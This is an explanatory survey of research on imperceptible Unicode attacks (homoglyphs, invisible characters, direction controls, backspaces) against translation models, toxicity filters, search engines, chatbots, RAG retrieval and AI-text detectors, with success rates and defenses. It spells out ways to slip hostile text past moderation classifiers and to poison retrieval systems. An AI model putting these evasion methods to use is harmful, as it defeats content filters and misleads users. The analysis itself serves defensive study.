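Boucher and colleagues tested five freely available models and three commercial services.

| Task | Model or service | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English-to-French translation | Facebook's Fairseq | 500 |
| | Google Translate | 20 |
| | Microsoft Azure | 20 |
| Toxicity detection | IBM's Toxic Content Classifier | 250 |
| | Google's Perspective | 50 |
| Entailment | RoBERTa, from Fairseq | 500, or 100 for targeted attacks |
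| Entity recognition | BERT | 500 |
| Emotion recognition | DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT | 500 |

In the entailment task, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In entity recognition, a model marks the names of people, places, organisations and other things.

All eight systems did worse on altered text, and their performance generally fell further as more alterations were allowed. The paper concludes that one alteration can significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and that three can "functionally" break most models. Homoglyphs, reordering and deletions cut the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%.

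For example, "You are a coward and a fool" had a toxicity score of 96.8%. After the program added five letters, each followed by a backspace, the score was 8.2%. The attack would fool an automatic filter, but many browsers don't carry out backspaces, so the victim might see "You akre aq Acoward and a fovJol" on a web page.

In an entailment example, the model assigned a 99.8% probability that "Oh, what a fool I feel!" contradicts "I am beyond proud." Inserting five invisible zero-width spaces into the first sentence reduced that probability to 0.3%.

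The researchers also compared their attacks with five earlier methods that use visible changes, such as misspellings and synonyms. On the entailment model, with a budget of ten, the imperceptible attacks did about as well as the visible ones, so their advantage is that readers don't notice them.

### Why invisible characters had no effect on three models

Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier, the entity recogniser or the emotion recogniser. The researchers suggest that the models' training data may have included these characters, or that the tokenizers may discard them.

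The tokenizer is the better explanation, as it was for the spam detectors described earlier. All three models are built on BERT, whose tokenizer normally deletes zero-width characters. Invisible characters did mislead the entailment model, RoBERTa, whose tokenizer keeps them.

This also explains why the other attacks still worked on those three models. BERT's tokenizer deletes direction controls and backspaces too, but the letters of a reordered word stay in the wrong order, and the extra letters in a deletion attack stay in the sentence. For example, removing the backspaces from the insult above leaves "fovJol", not "fool".

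### Forcing a particular answer

An attacker may want a specific wrong label, such as "joyful" for a hostile message. Boucher and colleagues tried to force every possible label on each sentence in three of the tasks.

| Task | Possible labels | Highest success with a budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, with the model's probabilities | 3 | 80.0% |
| Entailment, with only the chosen label | 3 | 79.6% |
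| Entity recognition | 4 | 90.2% |
| Emotion recognition | 6 | 79.2% |

These rates include attempts to force the label the model would have chosen anyway. With three labels, a third of the attempts succeed before anyone changes the text. Even if all of those still succeeded afterwards, the attack must have worked in at least 70% of the remaining attempts to reach 80.0% overall. The same calculation gives a minimum of 75% for changing the emotion to the attacker's target.

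The 90.2% figure for entity recognition is harder to interpret because the researchers counted an attack as successful if any token in the output had the target label. If the target was "person", a sentence that already named a person would count as a success with no alteration. An attack would also count as a success if it caused one fragment to get the target label, even if the model still labelled every real name correctly.

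The second row of the table matters most for real services, many of which show users only a decision, such as "removed" or "approved". Withholding the probabilities seems to give little protection, because the attack lost only 0.4 percentage points without them at this budget.

### Moving an attack from one service to another

Google Translate and Microsoft Azure charge for each request, so the researchers altered only 20 sentences for each service and reduced the search to three rounds. They then sent the sentences altered for Google to Azure, and vice versa. The altered sentences still reduced translation quality in both cases.

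An attacker can therefore prepare a text on one service and use it against another that has never received a suspicious request from them. The attack probably transfers because both services' models, though different, received broken words. The test used only 20 sentences in each direction, so it shows that transfer is possible but not how often it would succeed.

In 2022, *Fact-Saboteurs* used the same search method to hide evidence from systems that check claims against a collection of documents. The search looked for alterations that lowered the score the paper's own BERT classifier gave to the correct answer. These alterations often fell on the words that mattered most to the claim, such as names and main verbs. This made the classifier less accurate, and the effect transferred to a separate program that had more difficulty finding the altered documents.

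### Slowing a service down

A "sponge example" is an input that makes a model do an unusually large amount of computation. If many arrive at once, other customers may have to wait, or the service may stop responding.

Boucher and colleagues searched for sponge examples on the Fairseq translation model, again with 500 sentences and budgets up to five. All four kinds of perturbation slowed the model, and the researchers report that such attacks at least doubled the time per sentence. Reordering was in some ways the most effective. An earlier attack that inserted Chinese characters into Russian text had caused a larger slowdown, but the inserted characters were visible.

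Altered text can take longer to process because extra characters lengthen the model's input. The alterations may also make the model produce a much longer output, like the dozens of repetitions of "Et" above. A translation model produces its output one token at a time, so each repetition adds time.

The comparison between the kinds of perturbation is uneven because one unit of budget adds more text for some than for others. A homoglyph leaves the sentence the same length, while a swap adds ten control characters, so five swaps add 50, enough to double the length of a short sentence. An attacker could also slow a service by sending longer ordinary text, so imperceptible sponge examples are more useful when someone else submits the text, as when a company's staff submit documents they have received.

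### How far the results reach

The commercial tests were small. With 50 sentences, the margin of error on Perspective could be up to 14 percentage points either way. The results on the free models are much more reliable, but those models lacked any filters that a company might put in front of its own models.

The sentences were also short. On Azure, the researchers kept them under 50 characters, although the service accepted 10,000. Five changes in 50 characters affect one character in ten, but the same number in a ten-page document would leave nearly every sentence intact. An attacker would then have to make many more changes and search for longer, or pick out the important words as Pajola and Conti did.

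Another limitation is that the experiments allowed unlimited queries. A real service might notice a customer who sent 352 versions of the same sentence, or might charge enough to discourage it. Neither would be a reliable defense, though, because random alterations often worked, and a sentence altered to fool one service could also fool another. The Zero-Width attack strongly affected eight services without any trial queries.

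The researchers regard their figures as a lower bound, since a longer search might have found more harmful alterations. That is reasonable for the 2021 versions of the models they tested, but not for later versions, whose makers may have changed the tokenizer or cleaned the input.

### Later tests on language models

Other researchers have since built the method into testing tools. TextAttack, a free toolkit for attacking language software, includes all four kinds of perturbation and the evolutionary search. garak, which tests language models for weaknesses, takes a self-described "just try everything" approach with a set of prompts based on the paper.

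In December 2024, *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* applied the four kinds of attack to three OpenAI models. The researchers showed the models 300 programming problems with JavaScript solutions and asked whether the code matched the description, allowing only "Yes" or "No". They altered between 20% and 100% of the code, far more than the one to five changes made in the 2021 attacks. Every description was correct, so they always counted "Yes" as right. The table shows how often the models answered "Yes" with 20% and with 100% of the code altered.

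| Alteration | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 72.7%, then 16.3% | 46.3%, then 22.0% | 0.7%, then 2.3% |
| Invisible characters | 65.7%, then 47.7% | 66.3%, then 56.7% | 1.3%, then 0% |
| Deletions | 60.3%, then 15.3% | 34.7%, then 11.3% | 0.7%, then 1.3% |
| Homoglyphs | 86.7%, then 67.7% | 84.0%, then 64.3% | 1.0%, then 0.3% |

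Homoglyphs appear mildest partly because the researchers measured the homoglyph budget differently. They altered a percentage of the characters that have a homoglyph, whereas the other percentages are of all characters in the code.

GPT-4o seems to do far worse than the older models, but the researchers conclude that it was probably detecting the special characters and rejecting the code. They attribute this to "deterministic guardrails", a fixed rule that OpenAI had added. A fixed rule doesn't fit the results very well, because GPT-4o still answered "Yes" to 51 of the 6,000 altered prompts. It may instead have learned to reject such code, or been unable to read it.

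"No" may even be the better answer. JavaScript code whose letters are stored backwards, or with stray letters between them, generally won't run, so the stored program doesn't solve the problem even though it looks correct to a person. A programmer who asked a model to check copied code would want to know that.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it included no wrong descriptions. A model that always answered "Yes" would have scored 100% on the unaltered code without understanding any of it. Adding mismatched descriptions would show whether the models were comparing the code with the description. Asking GPT-4o to list any unusual characters would show whether it had detected them.

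All three models are now several generations old. In Graves's 2026 tests, some newer models could decode whole messages written in invisible characters. This suggests a few stray characters may confuse them less than they confused the 2021 translation models, but Graves didn't test translation or moderation.

### What the companies changed

Both groups told the companies about their findings. In his thesis, submitted in December 2023, Boucher reports that "virtually no changes" had followed in more than two years. The exception was Google Translate, which by then appeared to withstand homoglyphs and invisible characters but was still vulnerable to direction controls.

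Several makers of compilers and code editors had responded much faster to Trojan Source. Boucher suggests some reasons for the difference:

- Retraining a large model costs time and money.
- People who build operating systems expect to issue urgent repairs, while data scientists are less used to it.
- The press paid more attention to the attack on source code.
- Security teams and machine-learning teams could each expect the other to fix the problem.

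The cost of retraining is a weak reason to leave invisible characters in place, since a program can remove them before the text reaches the model. The last reason is more convincing, because the fault is a mismatch between the text that software displays and the text that the model receives, and neither the software team nor the model team is obviously responsible for it.

Boucher's check is now three years old, and companies can change an online service without announcing it. A customer can test a service by submitting the same sentences with and without alterations. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues offer a free generator and detector for such tests on their website, and have published all the altered sentences from their experiments. Those sentences would show whether the old attacks still work, but a service that resisted them could still fail on new ones, because the search tuned the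 originals to the models of 2021.

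## Hiding and surfacing pages in search engines

A search engine compares the words in a query with an index, a stored record of which words appear on which pages. An imperceptible change to the query or the indexed text can prevent a match. In 2021, Boucher and colleagues searched Google for "The meaning of life" and got about 990 million results. After they added 250 zero-width joiners, the query looked the same on the screen but returned no results.

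### Altered queries and altered pages

In the 2021 example, the attacker alters the query. This makes the results worse for one person, and the attacker must first get the altered text into that person's search box.

An attack on the index alters a page so that ordinary searches don't find it. Boucher and colleagues suggest that a dishonest company could hide bad news in its financial filings from the specialist search engines that stock analysts use. Anyone who opened the filings would still see it, so the company could say it had disclosed everything.

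An attacker can also combine the two, so that a page appears only for people who search for the altered term. Boucher and colleagues (2023) describe a campaign to promote an unproven drug. The attacker builds several websites that praise the drug, all with the same hidden alteration in its name. Once search engines have indexed the sites, the attacker posts the altered name on social media. A reader who copies it into a search engine finds only the attacker's sites, which look like independent endorsements. A journalist who types the name gets ordinary results and may never see the fake sites.

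### The altered copy of Wikipedia

To test this, the researchers copied Simple Wikipedia, an edition in easy English with 224,219 articles. They made eight versions of each article they used. One was an unaltered control, and the other seven altered the whole text:

- three put an invisible character between every two letters (a zero-width space, non-joiner or joiner)
- one replaced every character with a randomly chosen homoglyph
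- one stored the text backwards behind a right-to-left override
- two added an X and then a backspace or delete character throughout the text

For Google and Bing, the researchers put 100 randomly chosen articles on a public website and asked both companies to index it. They used all the articles for Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, because they could load text into it directly.

They defined three measures, in which S(x) is the first page of results for the ordinary query x, x′ is the altered query, and u′ is the altered page.

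- Disruption = 1 − |S(x) ∩ S(x′)| / |S(x)|, the share of the ordinary results that the altered query loses.
- Hiding = 1 if u′ is not in S(x), and 0 if it is.
- Surfacing = 1 if u′ is in S(x′), and 0 if it is not.

Suppose an ordinary search for "dog" returns ten pages, and the altered search returns three of those and seven new ones. Disruption is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If the attacker's page is one of the seven new results, hiding and surfacing are both 1. The drug campaign needs high scores on both, because its pages must appear in altered searches but not in ordinary ones.

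### Results on three search engines

The table shows average hiding and surfacing scores from Boucher's thesis, as percentages. For hiding, the researchers searched one version of the site at a time for the plain title. For surfacing, they searched all the versions together for the altered title.

| Alteration | Google: hidden, surfaced | Bing: hidden, surfaced | Elasticsearch: hidden, surfaced |
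|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 39% | 2%, 98% | 1%, 98% |
| Zero-width space | 100%, 45% | 100%, 87% | 100%, 0% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1%, 45% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 99% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2%, 34% | 100%, 73% | 100%, 99% |
| Homoglyphs | 100%, 97% | 100%, 71% | 100%, 99% |
| Right-to-left override | 100%, 98% | 79%, 100% | 100%, 99% |
| Backspace | 100%, 20% | 60%, 40% | 100%, 99% |
| Delete | 96%, 18% | 71%, 57% | 100%, 99% |

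Hiding pages was easier than surfacing them. Five of the seven alterations hid nearly every page from Google, but only homoglyphs and the override also surfaced pages reliably. On Bing, the zero-width space and non-joiner worked well for both hiding and surfacing pages.

In the homoglyph tests, the program selected look-alikes at random, so a reader might have noticed some of them. On Elasticsearch, the researchers also tried homoglyphs they had picked by hand for their close resemblance to the original characters, and these worked equally well. They did not repeat that test on Google or Bing.

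Elasticsearch's score of 0% for surfacing pages with zero-width spaces is odd. The researchers conclude that the software ignores these characters in queries. But in a second version of the test, which added the spaces only to the titles, Elasticsearch surfaced 99% of the pages. If it had ignored the characters, it would have searched for the plain title, which found none of those pages. Elasticsearch may instead have treated each zero-width space as a break between words. In the first test, it would then have searched for single letters, which nearly every article altered this way contains.

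### Why Google ignored two of the invisible characters

Google found at least 98% of the pages with joiners or non-joiners when the researchers searched for the plain title, so it must have ignored those characters. This also helps explain why it surfaced only 39% of the unaltered pages. Boucher suspects that Google treated the unaltered, joiner and non-joiner versions as duplicates and picked one at random to show. Each would then appear about a third of the time, which is close to the 39%, 34% and 45% in the table.

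The 2021 warning may have prompted the change, since the query that returned nothing contained joiners. Google also has a reason to ignore both characters even without attacks, because they occur inside words in Persian and other languages, and someone typing a query may leave them out. A zero-width space can mark the boundary between two words, as in Khmer, so deleting it could run the words together.

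### Pages missing from the index

The researchers spent a year trying to get the whole test site into Google's index, but some pages never got in. Bing indexed even fewer, so they launched a second copy of the site and combined the results. The percentages cover only indexed pages.

Gaps in the index don't weaken the hiding result, because nobody can find an unindexed page through the search engine, but they make the surfacing attack look easier than it was. If Google indexed only half of an attacker's pages, a surfacing rate of 97% of the indexed pages would mean that just under half of all the pages appeared.

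The gaps might have had little to do with the alterations. The site consisted of near-identical copies of Wikipedia articles, and search engines have good reason to skip duplicates. An attacker who wrote new pages might get more of them indexed.

Small samples also make the comparisons on Bing uncertain. With 50 pages, for example, a rate of 71% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

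### Altered questions on the open web

The tests on the copied site could not show how altered queries affect results when the search covers the rest of the web too. The researchers therefore took 100 yes-or-no questions from a public dataset, made between one and nine alterations at random places in each, and sent them to Google and Bing. The table shows the disruption with nine alterations.

| Alteration | Google | Bing |
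|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 68% | 87% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 21% | 61% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 86% |
| Homoglyphs | 77% | 88% |
| Direction controls | 99% | 98% |
| Delete | 66% | 90% |

With direction controls, three alterations were enough to replace about 90% of Google's results. The 21% for non-joiners suggests that Google ignored them less completely than it ignored joiners. Some of the difference could also be ordinary variation between searches, and the study doesn't report how much the results change when an unaltered question is repeated.

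The altered questions brought up 26,404 results that the plain ones had not. Many were on well-known sites, the most common being Wikipedia (1,351 results) and the paper-sharing site ResearchGate (1,132). The researchers did not check whether any of the pages were malicious.

The pages that came up most often did so by accident. One document with stray spaces between its letters appeared for 74 different questions on Bing, and a damaged PDF on a NASA website appeared for 59. The five most frequent pages all came up for questions with direction controls. Bing had probably broken those questions into fragments and matched them with pages whose text was broken up in the same way. An attacker could imitate such a page so that it appeared for many altered queries, but only people who sent one of those queries would see it.

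### Chatbots that search the web

When the study first appeared in April 2023, Microsoft had recently added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to Bing, and Google had released a rival called Bard. The researchers gave both chatbots the article titles from the test site, with and without alterations, in a new chat each time. They compared the web sources the chatbots cited and the wording of their answers.

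The override raised disruption of the cited sources by 100 percentage points relative to the control on both chatbots. Homoglyphs raised it by 93 points on Bing and 100 on Bard, and the other alterations raised it by 18 to 40 points. The wording of the answers followed the same pattern, though it changed more on Bard than on Bing.

These figures show that the chatbots often failed to recognise the altered titles. They don't show that an attacker could choose the sources, because the researchers didn't plant a page and check whether a chatbot cited it. A chatbot that said it couldn't read the text would also have scored as highly disrupted, even though that reply would protect the user. Newer products have since replaced both chatbots.

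### Summaries of altered pages

Search engines also summarise pages, so an attacker might alter a page to spoil its summary. The researchers tested this on 500 news articles and three free summarization models. Their program, Mikado, starts with an article in which every character is altered and then removes alterations it doesn't need:

1. It makes 20 copies of the altered article and removes 250 alterations at random from each.
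2. It summarises every copy and picks the one whose summary least resembles the summary of the original article.
3. If the BLEU score between those two summaries is still 0.1 or less (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), it keeps that copy and repeats the process. Otherwise it stops and returns the previous version.

On the one model the program used for this search, the average score was about 0.1 or lower for every kind of alteration. It stayed below 0.2 on the other two models, so the attacker doesn't need to know which model will summarise the page. The researchers left out direction controls because they couldn't reliably remove these characters from the summaries before comparing the wording.

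A low BLEU score can exaggerate the damage, because two good summaries may use different words. In one example, the original summary said that a director was leaving the film "Wonder Woman". The altered version scored 0.01, but it still said that the director and the studio had decided not to go ahead together. Another pair scored 0.21 and covered the same crime with different details. The experiment aimed only to make summaries worse. The researchers did not try to make a summary leave out one damaging fact, which would be more useful to an attacker. The same study found that a plagiarism checker missed every altered passage it received.

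### Whether people paste search terms

The drug campaign works only if people copy the altered name or click on something that searches for it, because retyping the name removes the alteration. The researchers correctly reply that the attacker needs only some readers to do this, but they don't measure how many people paste search terms. Pasting seems likely for a long drug name and much less so for a word like "dog".

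The alteration must also survive on the site where the attacker posts it. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a study of disguising authorship, cites a report that platforms block so many invisible characters that only the joiner and non-joiner remain usable. Google was already ignoring those two in 2023. However, Li and colleagues recovered all 130 of their invisible characters from LinkedIn and Reddit, so survival depends on the platform.

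Homoglyphs avoid this problem because a platform can't simply delete Cyrillic or Greek letters. The override is more fragile because the pasted name will appear backwards if the reader's selection misses the invisible control at the start.

Researchers could measure the behaviour by posting a harmless invented word in altered form, then comparing how many people searched for the altered and the plain spelling. Without such a test, the study shows that the search engines were vulnerable but not how many people a campaign would reach.

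### Fixes since the study

Boucher and colleagues reported the problem to the makers of Google and Bing before publishing. They proposed that search engines warn users about suspicious characters in the search box, or clean the text of both pages and queries before comparing them. No retest of either engine seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether homoglyphs and direction controls still work against them.

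Removing invisible characters should be straightforward. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written text, found that cleaning restored the exact original text of 97% of documents with zero-width characters. A search engine has an advantage over a translator because it can match queries against the cleaned text and still show the original page. Replacing homoglyphs requires more care. A program that always replaced Cyrillic letters with Latin look-alikes would turn the Russian word сор ("litter") into "cop" and mix up the results for both.

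### Hidden evidence in automated fact-checking

*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) also used altered pages, in this case from Wikipedia, to attack fact-checking systems. These systems can answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The table shows one system's accuracy when an attacker replaced the relevant sentences with altered ones or added altered copies beside the originals.

| Evidence | Accuracy on true claims | Accuracy on false claims |
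|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Altered copies added | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| Originals replaced | 39.7% | 50.3% |

The attack fails if a clean copy of the text remains searchable, so it works better for someone who controls the only source, such as a company with bad news in its filings, than for someone trying to hide a widely reported fact.

Replacing the original sentences with altered ones usually changed the system's answer to "not enough information", so a user would see no sign that the evidence existed. Altering one sentence per claim reduced total accuracy to 53.7%, and altering up to five reduced it to 45.0%. The attack also worked on claims that the researchers reworded after preparing the altered sentences.

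Another version of the attack needed only the program that ranks the sentences, not a fact-checking model. It chose alterations that pushed the evidence down the ranking. With a larger perturbation budget, the system retrieved only 16.5% of the altered sentences, and its accuracy on true claims fell to 25.9%.

### Retrieval by embeddings

Many newer search systems compare embeddings instead of words. A model converts each passage and each query into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the system returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then writes an answer from those passages.

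An embedding model's tokenizer can split an altered word into unfamiliar pieces, but the unaltered words around it also affect the embedding. Altering one name may therefore hide a passage less reliably from embedding-based search than from a search for exact words.

Direct evidence on Unicode alterations is limited. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) describes RAG-Pull, an attack on assistants that look up program code. The attacker puts invisible characters into queries or public code collections to steer the assistant towards malicious code, without knowing how its retrieval model works. *SAGE* (2025) tests five commercial embedding models on documents with character-level noise, inserted text and missing passages. It combines the results into one average, so we can't tell from it how much harm invisible characters alone would do.

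Getting a page into such a system may be easy. According to *DenialRAG* (2026), an attacker can use a Wikipedia edit or an indexed web page, and one planted document can be enough to produce a wrong answer of the attacker's choice. The system inserts retrieved text into the prompt automatically, and *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the model may treat it as trusted. By contrast, a person reading search results can notice an unfamiliar website before believing it.

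Attackers don't need Unicode to hide or surface pages. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) describes earlier attacks that planted typing errors or hid text in a document's formatting. *UniC-RAG* (2025) describes passages designed to match many different queries, which the tested systems retrieved 93.2% of the time on average. Because those passages appear for anyone who asks a suitable question, the system's owner is more likely to find them than a page that appears only for a term altered with Unicode, which ordinary testing would miss.

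Splitting documents into chunks may also disrupt an altered term less than a planted passage. *Confundo* (2026) notes that real systems do this before indexing, which can cut a planted passage in two and make it harder to retrieve. An altered name is only one word long and can appear many times on a page, so most copies would survive intact.

The query is a greater obstacle because some assistants rewrite a user's question before searching. A model that recognises the altered name may write it in ordinary letters, and the search would then miss the page the attacker meant the user to find.

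## Altered characters in plagiarism and AI-text detection

Teachers and publishers use plagiarism checkers and AI-text detectors to check where a text came from. A plagiarism checker looks for passages that also appear in known documents, such as web pages and earlier student essays. An AI-text detector usually has no original to compare with, so it uses statistical patterns in the wording to estimate whether a language model wrote the text. Homoglyphs and invisible characters can disrupt both tools, and can also cause a detector to misclassify a person's own writing as AI-generated.

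### How one letter breaks a match

A simple plagiarism checker cuts each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and counts how many a submission shares with a known source. A copied passage of 20 words contains 16 such sequences. If one letter of the tenth word is Cyrillic, the five sequences that include that word no longer match.

| Altered words | Sequences that still match | Share |
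|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 100% |
| 10th | 11 | 69% |
| 10th and 15th | 6 | 38% |
| 5th, 10th and 15th | 1 | 6% |
| 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th | 0 | 0% |

Altering four letters is enough to hide the whole passage from a plagiarism checker. Commercial checkers may tolerate a few mismatched words, but they still need some matching text to find the source.

### How one letter changes a probability

Many AI-text detectors run the text through a language model and record how probable the model considered each token. Text written by a model tends to contain more probable tokens than text written by a person. A common summary is perplexity:

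Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. A low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text.

Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, so its perplexity is 2. If a Cyrillic letter splits one word into three unfamiliar pieces, each with a probability of 0.01, the sentence has twelve tokens and a perplexity of about 5.3. It now looks more like human writing to a detector that relies on perplexity.

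Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine text. In *SilverSpeak*, Creo and Pudasaini (2024) examined how one of these, ArguGPT, represented academic abstracts internally. Unaltered human and AI abstracts formed separate clusters. After the researchers replaced 10% of the characters with homoglyphs, both kinds fell into a third cluster, where the classifier could no longer tell them apart.

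A watermark detector looks for a pattern that the language model added on purpose. In one scheme, the previous token determines a "green" list, and the model favours tokens from that list as it writes. The detector counts the green tokens, g, among all T tokens and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where γ is the share of tokens that would be green by chance. If γ is 0.25, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. Finding 100 gives a z of 8.2, which is very unlikely to be chance. A homoglyph changes the token it belongs to and the green list for the next one, so the count drifts back towards 50. With 55 green tokens, z is only 0.8.

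### Tests of plagiarism checkers

*Plagiarism Detection in Texts Obfuscated with Homoglyphs* (2017) reported that most plagiarism detection systems of the time could not detect copying disguised with homoglyphs. It proposed restoring the ordinary letters with Unicode's table of confusables, or matching altered words to their originals by a similarity score.

In *Some students plagiarism tricks, and tips for effective check* (2021), Elkhatat, Elsaid and Almeer copied 7,500 words from Wikipedia and tested nine academic plagiarism checkers on the text before and after replacing every a, e and o with a look-alike. All nine found at least 91% of the unaltered copy. With the altered copy, three of them (Turnitin, iThenticate and PlagAware) still found at least 80%, a fourth found between 40% and 80%, and the other five found less than 40%.

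In their 2023 study of search engines, Boucher and colleagues tested Grammarly's plagiarism checker. They altered 50 quotations as heavily as each method allowed and entered them by hand. Grammarly missed every quotation altered with invisible characters, homoglyphs or a right-to-left override. The researchers couldn't test deletions because the browser applied the control characters before the text reached the checker. They don't report how many of the unaltered quotations Grammarly recognised, so some of the misses may have had another cause.

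### What the checkers now flag

Several vendors treat replaced characters as a warning sign. According to Turnitin's *Integrity Flags in the new, enhanced Similarity Report*, the software restores the original characters before it looks for matches and marks the replacements for the teacher to review. The teacher therefore sees the same match as if the student hadn't disguised the copied essay, along with a sign that someone may have tried to hide it.

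Other products also look for altered characters. Compilatio identifies the document's main language and then checks for characters that don't fit it. Inspera's *Manipulation Analysis* highlights and counts letters from other alphabets. Copyleaks' *Detecting Text Manipulation* describes a check that covers both plagiarism and AI detection.

These are the vendors' own descriptions, which are weaker evidence than a test. Unicheck, for example, says in an undated post that it decided to add detection of replaced characters, but it was among the five products that did badly in the 2021 test. The post may be newer than the test, or the feature may have failed on that file.

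### The first attacks on AI-text detectors

In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, Wolff and Wolff (2020) ran a detector based on RoBERTa on 5,000 texts by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and measured how many the detector recognised as machine-written.

| Change to the text | Recognised as machine-written |
|---|---|
| None | 97.44% |
| Some a's and e's replaced with Cyrillic letters, 1.5% of all characters | 13.57% |
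| Every a and e replaced | 0.26% |
| 5% of words misspelled | 22.68% |

Wolff and Wolff also used a smaller version of GPT-2 to predict each word and recorded where the actual word ranked among the predictions, from most to least likely. The average rank was 14 for machine text, 128 for human text and 371 for altered machine text, so the altered text was even less predictable than human writing. They concluded that the detector had learned to recognize machine text and classified anything else as human.

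### The RAID benchmark and SilverSpeak

Later studies covered many more detectors. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, a collection of more than six million texts from 11 language models in eight genres, including news, recipes and poetry. They set each detector to flag 5% of unaltered human texts, then measured how many AI texts it caught.

| Detector | Unaltered AI text caught | With homoglyphs |
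|---|---|---|
| Originality (commercial) | 85.0% | 9.3% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 37.7% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 59.3% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 66.5% | 66.2% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 24.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text | 56.7% | 21.3% |

Originality performed best of these detectors on unaltered text and worst on altered text. GPTZero's performance hardly changed, perhaps because it restores the ordinary letters before analyzing the text, though the researchers could not inspect its internals to confirm this.

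Creo and Pudasaini tested seven detectors on collections of 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts, and altered both the human and the AI texts. They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for results no better than chance. The table gives some of the scores for academic abstracts, and its last row gives the average over all detectors and collections.

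| Detector | Unaltered | 5% of characters replaced | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguGPT | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Binoculars | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Detectors that score near 0 can make opposite errors. Most of the detectors classified nearly all the heavily altered texts as human-written, but Ghostbuster and DetectGPT classified nearly all of them as AI-generated, including those that people had written.

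### Human text with the same alterations

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) examined this second kind of error in nine detectors. Most earlier tests altered only the AI text and compared it with clean human text. This study altered both, after setting each detector to flag 1% of clean human documents. The table shows some of the results on RAID texts.

| Detector | AI text caught: unaltered | AI text caught: homoglyphs | AI text caught: zero-width spaces | Human text flagged: homoglyphs | Human text flagged: zero-width spaces |
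|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 16% | 80% | 0% | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT using GPT-Neo | 69% | 8% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT using GPT-2 | 38% | 61% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Lastde | 41% | 69% | 22% | 71% | 10% |
| Average log-likelihood | 21% | 11% | 95% | 0% | 98% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The log-likelihood detector flags nearly all text that contains zero-width spaces, whether a human or an AI wrote it. Adding them raises its detection rate for AI text from 21% to 95%, but it also flags 98% of human documents with the same characters. This is probably because the test inserts a zero-width space after every other character. The language model soon assigns a high probability to each new one, which makes the whole text look predictable and therefore machine-written.

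The one-sided comparison is misleading. AUROC, a standard measure, is the probability that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, so 0.5 is chance. This detector's AUROC rose from 0.752 to 0.996 when the researchers altered only the AI text, but fell to 0.576 when they altered both the AI and human texts.

The same alteration can cause opposite errors in similar detectors. Homoglyphs made Fast-DetectGPT miss most AI text with one underlying language model and flag most human text as AI-written with another. With a pair of larger models, Fast-DetectGPT was more accurate on clean text but flagged 99.9% of human documents that contained zero-width spaces.

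The study describes the writers of these documents as innocent, but hardly anyone types a zero-width space after every other letter by accident. Its figures show what could happen to a person whose text someone else, or a tool they used, had heavily altered, but not what a few stray characters would do.

### Why the disguise is easy to find

Altered text can mislead a detector only if nobody checks the characters. A scan for words that mix scripts finds Cyrillic letters inside English words, and searching for zero-width characters is even simpler. An ordinary spell-checker may also help. Wolff and Wolff noticed that Google Docs underlined some of their altered words.

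Cleaning the text first usually restores the detector's normal performance. The 2026 study removed zero-width characters, replaced look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC. With thresholds unchanged, all nine detectors again caught as much AI text as before the zero-width attack. The log-likelihood detector's false-positive rate fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. After the homoglyph attack, detection recovered to between 86% and 104% of its original level. The study based its table on the substitutions in RAID, so detection might have recovered less if the attack had used unfamiliar homoglyphs.

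Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, got a similar result with a RoBERTa detector. Replacing 20% of the characters with look-alikes let 41% of AI texts evade detection. NFKC normalization alone made no difference because it leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged. Mapping the look-alikes to Latin letters cut the evasion rate to 2%.

Word substitutions are harder to undo than altered characters. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%, and cleaning the text could not restore the original words.

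### Honest writers with stray characters

An unusual character in a text does not show how it got there. Someone who writes in both Russian and English may switch keyboard layouts many times an hour. On the standard Russian layout, the key for Latin c produces Cyrillic с, which looks the same. A writer who starts typing "conclusion" in the wrong layout may notice the mistake only at the second letter and correct only that letter, leaving the Cyrillic с in the word.

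A quotation copied from a website can also bring in soft hyphens or zero-width spaces. A PDF stores the shapes to draw on the page, with a separate table that maps each shape to a character. If that table is faulty, the extracted text may contain the wrong characters even though the page looks right. Creo and Pudasaini point out that scientific papers also contain many legitimate Greek letters.

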